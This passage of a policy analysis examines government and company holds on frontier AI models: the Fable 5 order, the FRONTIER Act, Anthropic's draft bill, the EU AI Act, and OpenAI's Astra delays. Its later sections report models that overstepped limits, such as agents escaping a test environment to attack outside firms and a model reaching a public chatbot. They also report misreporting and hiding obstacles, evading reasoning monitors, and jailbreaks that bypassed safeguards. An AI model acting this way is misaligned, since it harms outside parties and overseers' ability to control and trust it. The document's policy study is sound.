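The order against Anthropic was an obvious test of Castro's warning about political revenge, because the company was already in a dispute with the Department of War. Just Security noted that nobody had explained why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's models, yet only Anthropic received an order.

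The request to OpenAI counts against the simplest version of this suspicion, since a government interested only in punishing Anthropic would have left OpenAI alone. thezvi drew the same conclusion, though he still expected Anthropic to face more distrust. But OpenAI had weeks of discussion, a limited launch and a rough date for the full one, while Anthropic had 90 minutes. This is partly because Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, so officials who feared a flaw in Fable 5 had more reason to hurry. The public evidence does not show whether that explains the whole difference.

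A hold without criteria also lets officials ask for things that have nothing to do with the danger. When the controls ended, Anthropic published a list of commitments to the government. Some address the jailbreak directly, such as reporting serious new ones quickly and letting officials test the fixes. Others go well beyond it, including dedicated teams to work on shared government priorities and a significant allocation of computing power for government testing and research. Anthropic presents these as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, and it may have wanted to offer them anyway. But it made the promises while the government controlled whether it could sell its best product, and nobody outside the talks can tell which ones were conditions of release. The same is true of OpenAI's undisclosed "many changes". OpenAI also reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in the company,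 though Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies".

Choosing customers one at a time adds a kind of favouritism that ordinary licensing lacks. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, but not which hospitals may buy it first. Conner imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that anything similar happened. Even so, the 20 companies that got GPT-5.6 early had a tool their competitors lacked, and those competitors had no published standard on which to base a complaint.

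The case for intervening is still serious. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 gives the public the same underlying model with only safeguards added. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Officials who learn that a model's safeguards have failed will use whatever power they have, and Just Security adds that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had no alternative to private, one-off directives.

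### What a trigger, a deadline and an appeal would have changed

These holds covered as few models as opponents of universal approval could ask for, but they still produced the secrecy, uncertain waits and room for favouritism that those opponents expect from licensing. Limiting a rule to specific models therefore doesn't remove these problems unless the law also says what justifies a hold, how long it lasts and who can overturn it.

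After the ban, Anthropic began drafting a possible trigger for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could discover it.

By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first. Under a law that allowed a hold only above a certain total, Fable 5 would probably have been released as soon as someone had run the comparison with other models. But the companies writing the scale would be the ones it restrained, so they would have a reason to set the bar high. The scale also would not have covered GPT-5.6, because officials were worried about that model's general ability. To address that concern, they needed the capability threshold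 that Trump's order required, which the agencies had not finished in June.

A deadline would have made the most measurable difference. If every hold, including partners-only previews, had lapsed after seven days unless officials published evidence for extending it, and they had published none, the five models would have lost 35 release-days instead of 75. Even if it had been in force, the 30-day limit in Trump's order would not have shortened the 13-day delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, because the whole delay fell in the partners-only stage, which the limit does not cover.

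The drawback of a seven-day limit is that some fixes would not have been ready. Anthropic might have had to restore Fable 5 without its new classifier, which would have mattered little if Anthropic's own tests were right. Nobody outside the talks can say how much a limit would have mattered for GPT-5.6. If CAISI found serious faults that OpenAI then repaired, the delay may have been well worth it. If the government had been required to publish at least a summary of its reasons, outsiders could have judged the delay, and the next developer would have known what to fix before launch.

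An appeal would have to be much faster than ordinary litigation. Legion filed its case 11 days after the shutdown, and the controls ended seven days after that. A judge or panel would need to see the secret evidence and rule within days, and the developer would need written reasons to argue against. Customers such as Legion would also need the right to bring a case, because a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate.

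Conner proposes that Congress give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He wants these protections to apply whatever legal authority officials use, which would close the gap that Sexton's plan leaves in export law.

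## Proposals for holds on specific models: the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, contains much of what Conner wants. It would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a specific frontier model for a limited time. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, and the decision could eventually be challenged in court. Developers would not need permission for an ordinary release. Obernolte spent months negotiating the underlying draft with Lori Trahan, who wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to support it, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank. In the autumn Anthropic circulated a rival bill that would have a judge decide whether to stop a model.

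### What the Commerce Secretary could order

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary may act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also play one of these parts in the incident:

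- it gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. The emergency power covers every developer of such a model, however small, and applies to training and internal use as well as release.

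The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. Normally the Secretary must first give the developer a warning and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can skip the warning but must explain why in writing. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.

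A final order requires a written finding that states the supporting facts, and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Every order must list the conditions for lifting it, and if the developer applies to have it lifted, the Secretary has 14 days to answer. The Secretary must also publish final orders, with some redactions, and notify Congress of any order within three days. A developer that disobeys an order can be fined up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully break one face up to ten years in prison.

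All this is a large improvement on June, when Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and the government never published its order. Anthropic could also have argued at a hearing that the help Fable 5 gave was "publicly available", because it had found that other models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do. Officials could have replied that another clause, which disregards information people can get elsewhere, counts only sources "other than a foundation model".

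The bill's weak point is its appeal process. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, conducts the hearing, although the department must share the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence supports the order". Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The ban on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended before a judge looked at the evidence. Even after a final order, the federal district court in Washington could overturn the decision only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and the model would stay blocked during the review unless the court decided otherwise.

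The bill would partly close the gap in export law that Sexton's plan leaves open. Any official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill, and a developer could sue to stop any attempt to do so by other means. But officials who cited a smaller danger, or a worry about foreign access, could still try to use export controls, so a developer might get fewer safeguards when the alleged danger was less serious.

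### Who would gather the evidence

The Secretary can stop a danger only if someone reports it, so the bill requires the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. This duty applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years.

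The assessor gets access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. It judges whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks, including the risks from internal use. It reports to the developer and the department at the same time, at least every six months. If new information invalidates an earlier report, the assessor has seven days to file another. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. But the assessor cannot approve or block a release.

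Licensing gives the department some control over the quality of this work. An assessor must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix. But victims of a catastrophe could sue an assessor only for wilful misconduct, so a merely careless assessor would face little risk of being held liable. The developer also chooses which licensed assessor to hire, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient.

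The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders from the start, but evidence from licensed assessors would come later. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an assessor after the department licensed the first one with room for a client. If the bill became law in March 2027, the largest developers might not need an assessor until the autumn of 2028. In the meantime, officials would depend on CAISI, the developers' own reports and warnings from companies such as Amazon.

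### Anthropic's framework

The rules Anthropic proposes would apply to Anthropic itself, one of the few companies large enough to be covered. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained why the company had started asking for binding rules. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. After Mythos, Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough.

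Amodei modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would have to examine powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, for the risk of losing control of them, and for their ability to automate AI research in ways that make those dangers worse. The government could then block a model, or reverse its release, if the risks were unacceptable. This is looser than the FAA's approval requirement for aircraft, under which an airline cannot carry passengers in a new design until the agency has certified it. Amodei would make the tests compulsory but leave the government to establish that a model is too dangerous.

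Anthropic (2026) published the details the same month in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure, and whose AI revenue exceeds $500 million a year or whose AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models and publish the results. Every six months they would also publish a report on the overall risks, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. A government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

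1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as released, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency can act on the first three violations without proving that a model is dangerous, so a developer could not escape a hold by keeping evaluators away. The remedies are fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already on sale. Outside extreme cases, the ban therefore applies to the developer's next model, while the one that caused the concern stays available.

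Anthropic also suggests safeguards against overreach. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, although in an emergency it could get a temporary restriction that would lapse unless a court upheld it. It could act only on the four violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions through a fast court procedure.

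Anthropic presents these safeguards and remedies as options for legislators to combine, so the framework could produce anything from a strong regulator to one that must go to court every time. The limit on the agency's own judgement would keep it from acting on some threats. If an intelligence service learned that criminals were using a model to plan an attack on a power grid, but the evaluator had found nothing wrong, the agency would have no violation to act on. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 also came from outside any formal evaluation.

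### The draft bill of October 2026

By October Anthropic had turned part of the framework into a bill and shown it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. That list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers.

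Only the Commerce Department could seek a hold, and only from a federal judge in Washington. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains why a hold would be hard to get. The department would have to make a detailed case separate from the outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm a hold would do to the developer, its users and the public.

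Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", points out that it doesn't also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the calculation for false holds and missed dangers, this is like telling the judge to weigh *H*, the harm of blocking a safe model, without mentioning *M*, the harm of releasing a dangerous one. A sensible judge would consider *M* anyway, since the case would be about a catastrophe, but the developer's lawyers could use the wording to argue for caution about holds.

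The draft's rules for outside evaluation are also weaker than the framework's. Evaluators would register with the department but could certify themselves, while the framework suggested licensing, government ratings and, in high-stakes cases, random assignment to developers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override state safety laws such as California's SB 53, so only Congress could tighten the rules later. Anthropic wrote in June that Congress should not override state law without a rigorous federal system.

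Critics think Anthropic made these choices to protect itself. The bill would prevent most of the government from doing to Anthropic what it did in June. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi concludes that the company worries more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. Ketan Ramakrishnan, quoted in the same piece, called the bill "astonishingly bad".

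Bullock views the draft more favorably, calling it "pretty reasonable" and saying that no other frontier developer has proposed as much, although he too finds it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He adds that someone who takes safety seriously might want weaker emergency powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly. The draft has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security, continuous auditing and auditors' access to information.

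Anthropic's interest in the outcome justifies reading the bill closely, but it doesn't show that the bill is wrong. Any developer that lost its best product for 18 days over a weak warning would want a judge involved, and the public also benefits if officials cannot use safety as a pretext. Combining a demanding court test with self-certified evaluators is harder to defend, because the judge would need strong evidence and the evaluators gathering it would have commercial reasons not to find any.

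Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics in a statement discussed in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino agreed that the bar for a hold "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and compared the court procedure to the one for urgent dangers at work. thezvi answered that workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order before the employer is notified, and that models need at least the same treatment because some mistakes with them would be permanent.

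Cimino promised to narrow the override of state laws and said Anthropic was working on rules for evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reported the planned revision on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Baker Botts's summary of 5 November still describes the original court procedure and threshold.

### The Senate draft and the European Commission's power

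The bill that Senate negotiators were writing in September would have let the government block a model without going to court first, and Stan reports that the developer could then have challenged the decision in federal court. Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. The talks stalled before the negotiators had published any text or agreed on how much power the government should have and who would run the tests.

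The European Union already has a power of this kind. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, where "necessary and appropriate". The law sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for such a request. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

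The Commission can therefore act on a much wider range of dangers than the American bills would allow, including threats to public health or fundamental rights. The law sets no expiry date for a restriction. A developer can challenge a restriction in the EU's courts, but filing a case does not by itself suspend it.

### One model under each procedure

Suppose an American company earns $10 billion a year and has just released a model called Osprey. On day 0, its outside evaluator finds a short prompt that gets past the safeguards and that anyone could copy. With the prompt, Osprey can shut down a simulated electricity grid without human help, and the evaluator thinks a real attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage.

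Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must tell the Secretary by day 3. If the Secretary warns the company first and it quickly blocks the prompt, the Secretary may never issue an order. If the Secretary judges the danger too urgent for a warning and serves a provisional order on day 4, Osprey comes off the market that day. The company asks for a hearing on day 6, so it must get a decision by day 36. If the Secretary issues a final order that day, the hold can last until day 126 before it needs renewal. The company can sue on day 37, and the court must set a timetable by day 47. Fixing the problem would be quicker, because if the company blocks the prompt and applies to have the order lifted on day 14, it gets an answer by day 28.

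Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator's finding is the fourth violation. If legislators chose to include provisional remedies, the agency could restrict Osprey at once but would then have to persuade a court within a set period. Otherwise, Osprey would stay on sale until the court ruled.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the evaluator also reports by day 3, but the Commerce Department then has to build its own case. If it files on day 10 and the judge grants a hold on day 24, attackers will have had the model for 20 days longer than under the FRONTIER Act. If the evaluator was wrong and the judge refuses the hold, customers lose nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have lost at least ten release-days, even if the company got the order lifted as early as day 14.

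The Senate draft would probably have taken Osprey off the market first and left the company to sue, though the negotiators never agreed on the test for blocking a model. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office might learn of the problem from the company or from the AI Office's panel of independent scientists. The office could demand documents, test Osprey itself and discuss remedies with the company before the Commission asked for a withdrawal. If the company refused, the Commission could fine it up to $300 million.

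| Procedure | Who stops the model | What they must show | Is the model on sale during the dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, perhaps through a court | One of four violations | Depends on the options chosen |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The same scale of harm, from fewer causes | Yes, until the judge rules |
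| Senate draft | The government | That the model is unsafe, by a test still undecided | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | That a restriction is necessary and appropriate | No, if the developer complies |

### Whether a hold can come before the harm

All these procedures start when somebody notices a danger. If nobody does, a system of holds allows the model's release, whereas an approval requirement keeps it off the market. Critics also fear that a threshold of $1 billion or 50 casualties will be met only after a disaster. thezvi argues that even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July would not have triggered anything.

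That claim is too strong for emergency orders, because both bills require only a risk of damage on that scale, not the damage itself. After the Hugging Face attack, the Secretary could have argued that models able to escape once might do far worse the next time, although OpenAI's lawyers would have stressed how little harm the models had done. A reporting duty need not depend on the damage either. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, and Cimino says that Anthropic's draft requires a report when a model escapes and gets into outside systems.

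A different flaw in the threshold is that it counts only damage from a single incident. Suppose a model would help criminals carry out 500 separate ransomware attacks that cost $10 million each. The total is $5 billion, but the Secretary could not act unless officials could treat the attacks as one incident. By contrast, the Secretary might be able to act against a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a single $2 billion disaster, if that chance counted as "material", even though its expected damage is only $2 million. Congress could fix this by letting officials add up related incidents over, say, a year.

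The standard of proof matters as much as the size of the threshold. If a month-long hold on a safe model costs its users $50 million and a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in damage, the rule for false holds and missed dangers makes a hold worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds about 5%. A Secretary who needs only adequate evidence of a material risk could act at roughly that point, but a judge who decides the question afresh might want proof that an attack was likely. If the chance were 30%, leaving the model on sale would have an expected cost of $300 million, compared with $35 million for the hold, yet a judge who required 50% would still refuse the hold. Anthropic's bill could keep its court procedure and avoid this mistake by defining how probable a risk must be.

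Supporters of holds reply to the timing objection that compulsory tests and outside evaluators will provide the evidence in advance. This is sound in principle, and Amodei's proposal depends on it, but the FRONTIER Act does not require an outside assessment of each model before release. A developer must publish its own risk assessments by launch, while the assessor reports on the company as a whole. If the developer released a new model a week after one of these reports, the next might not come for almost six months, unless the assessor noticed a problem sooner. Developers below the $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds need no licensed assessor, though the larger of them would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans.

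The timing matters most for open-weight models. An emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly work with them, but not others who have already downloaded the weights. The bill lists publishing weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment, but it lets the developer publish its report on the same day as the weights. Requiring the developer to give the weights to an outside assessor 30 days before publishing them would give officials time to act before a release that cannot be undone.

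The reply also fails if a developer can skip the tests cheaply. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for not hiring an assessor or for denying it access. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could pay that fine with less than 2% of its revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which would be a stronger threat. Anthropic's framework deals with the problem more directly by letting the agency ban further releases until the developer has completed its evaluations. Anthropic's draft bill lacks this trigger and allows the agency to block a model only when there is an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Restoring the trigger would let officials stop a developer that refused testing without having to prove a danger that only the tests could reveal.

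Both approaches depend on having enough good evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many evaluators there are and whether they can meet demand. A shortage would delay the whole system, because the largest developers' duty to hire an assessor begins only after Commerce has licensed one that can take on a client.

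## Holds that companies imposed on their own models

Congress has not passed any of the bills on targeted holds, but developers have held back models voluntarily. In 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Mythos case provides the best evidence so far on the main argument for delay, that defenders use the time to repair their systems.

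### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing the model's hacking ability (Anthropic, 2026). This limited release began Project Glasswing. In tests the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic had not trained the model for security work. Its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

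About 50 partners had access at first, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

The public waited 63 days, until 9 June, for Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) calls a safer version of Mythos. A week earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. Anthropic did not need outside approval to decide that Fable 5's safeguards were ready.

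### How much defenders repaired

Anthropic published its most detailed figures in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 22 May, 45 days into the limited release. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic gave no total for the flaws that partners had fixed.

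It did give one for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 of these projects.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
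| Patched | 75 |

The 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked for them directly. Maintainers had fixed about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, and about 1% of the possible serious flaws the model flagged.

Anthropic gives reasons to expect more fixes later. Maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably also fixed flaws without announcing it. But the company concedes that the low number reflects a real problem. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked for fewer reports because they could not keep up. At 75 fixes every 45 days, the other 455 flaws would have taken about nine more months.

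A patch also protects only the people who install it, and the industry usually allows about 45 days for that. For a flaw found on the first day of the limited release and patched two weeks later, those 45 days would have ended around day 60, just before Fable 5 came out. For almost every flaw found after the first week, they would have ended after Fable 5's release. Defenders still had more time than this suggests, because Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep attackers from using its full abilities. The more important date is when someone releases a comparable model without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months.

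A uniform 63-day wait with no outside access would have allowed some of the same repairs. A waiting period does not restrict internal use, so Anthropic could still have scanned the open-source projects and reported the flaws, although nothing would have obliged it to. Other companies could have used models already on sale. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with the public model Opus 4.7, mostly in their own code. But the partners would not have had Mythos Preview, and if Mozilla's experience is typical, they would have found about a tenth as many flaws with older models.

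The delay kept the tool from attackers, but the repairs happened because the company gave it to people who could use it. This favours a delay with staged access and weakens the case for a fixed period in which nobody outside the company has the model. It also suggests that funding open-source maintainers might achieve more than a longer delay.

These figures are limited evidence because Anthropic sells security products and chose which results to publish, and because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Nobody has measured how many attacks the repairs prevented, which is what a legislator would most want to know.

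### OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's holds in August affected training as well as release, and had two separate causes. After its agents attacked outside companies in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Then, on the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities.

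*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two conditions, either of which places a model at that level. The model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI acted before it knew whether Astra met either condition, which is a much lower trigger than the imminent risk of catastrophe that the FRONTIER Act requires.

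OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A significant number of jobs were still on hold on 18 August, and the company restarted its largest training run only on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen that test's known flaws in training, OpenAI also tried it on 20 newer ones, and during those tests Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer.

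Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI announced the delay. OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date, so outsiders cannot say how many days the hold added. The company planned to let government agencies and a few safety organisations test the model during the delay, but it announced no programme like Glasswing for defenders. In June the government had commented on each of OpenAI's customers for GPT-5.6. This time a White House official said only that the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

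The first customers were organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that other paying users and developers would follow "in the coming days". Semafor reported that the early access was meant to let businesses fix vulnerabilities, but a few days is far too short when one serious flaw takes two weeks to patch. The main protection was that OpenAI withheld Astra's strongest hacking abilities from most customers. A small group of testers had them first, and OpenAI planned to give them to more defenders later.

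This kind of staging let most people use the model for other work without a long wait. But OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including defensive security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that for developers using the programming interface, a flagged task stops. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the arrangement, since Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue.

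Before release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models were given very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also added automatic monitoring of Astra's reasoning and actions, and required an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, before its own staff could use the model.

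OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Britain's AISI later found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. The two sets of tests may have measured different things, but a decision based only on OpenAI's tests would have missed the disagreement.

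### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in testing, and disclosed the decision on 28 September. The model sometimes went ahead without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and failed to report accurately what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

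Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but a model that keeps going despite obstacles may also keep going when the obstacle is a limit its user has set. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work.

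OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, 50 days after it cancelled GPT-6.1. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade than they would have if GPT-6.1 had come out in October. GPT-6 Astra remained on sale in the meantime, so they lost much less than if they had had no model to use.

It is hard to tell how much the hold improved the product. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the new model, has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model hides obstacles it ran into. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The new Astra was also better at evading monitoring in some tests. The press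 reports did not name the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 did badly on, so outsiders cannot tell whether its replacement passed them or OpenAI accepted a similar result.

No bill for targeted holds would have stopped GPT-6.1, because a model that misreports its work does not by itself threaten mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Companies can apply a stricter standard than the law to faults like this, and they have a commercial reason to, since few customers would keep paying for an assistant that lies about what it has done. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is therefore weak evidence that a developer would hold back a model that its customers loved but that endangered other people. The delay of GPT-6 Astra is better evidence, because the victims of a cyberattack would mostly not be customers.

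### When a company will hold

These holds show that developers can find dangers before release and act on them faster than the proposed legal procedures would. They reveal little about models whose developers tested badly or launched despite the results, because those cases may never become public. The evidence also comes from two companies with large safety teams and a lot of public attention.

A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, two months before it announced Mythos Preview. In its revised policy, quoted by Axios, the company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

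That argument has some force, because two rivals may both launch too early even when each would prefer a shared delay. Anthropic's position is at least consistent, since in June it called for a pause mechanism that would bind developers worldwide. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which says that competitive pressure keeps any one laboratory from slowing down alone.

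The argument is weaker for release than for training, because a developer that delays a launch loses sales but can still use the model and build the next one. This may be why Anthropic could drop its pledge on training and still hold back Mythos Preview soon afterwards. Anthropic also led its rivals at the time, and nobody knows whether it would have waited 63 days if a competitor had been about to launch a similar model.

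OpenAI retained the stricter commitment. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development of Astra until it had adequate safeguards, and in September Lehane repeated that the company would slow or stop systems it could not make safe. But OpenAI wrote the framework and plans to revise it, and no outside body has to approve the changes.

### Dangers that come before release

In July OpenAI's agents got out of a closed testing environment and broke into the systems of at least two outside companies, trying to improve their scores on a hacking test. An approval requirement, a waiting period or a hold on release would not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the models itself, not releasing them. One of the models was already on sale, and a longer pre-launch review of the unreleased one might have meant more of the testing during which the attack took place.

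After testing its safeguards again, OpenAI said it believed that the protections on its public products at the time, which this test lacked, would have prevented the attack. Testers often need a model without its safeguards, so the test environment has to be secure enough to make up for their absence. At the time, OpenAI did not monitor every test and training run in which models used tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company extended its monitoring in August. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September another research model, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot during training. The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff stopped the run only about two and a half hours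 later. If the August standard covered that alert, they took about five times as long as it allowed. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company has since resumed training with internet access cut off.

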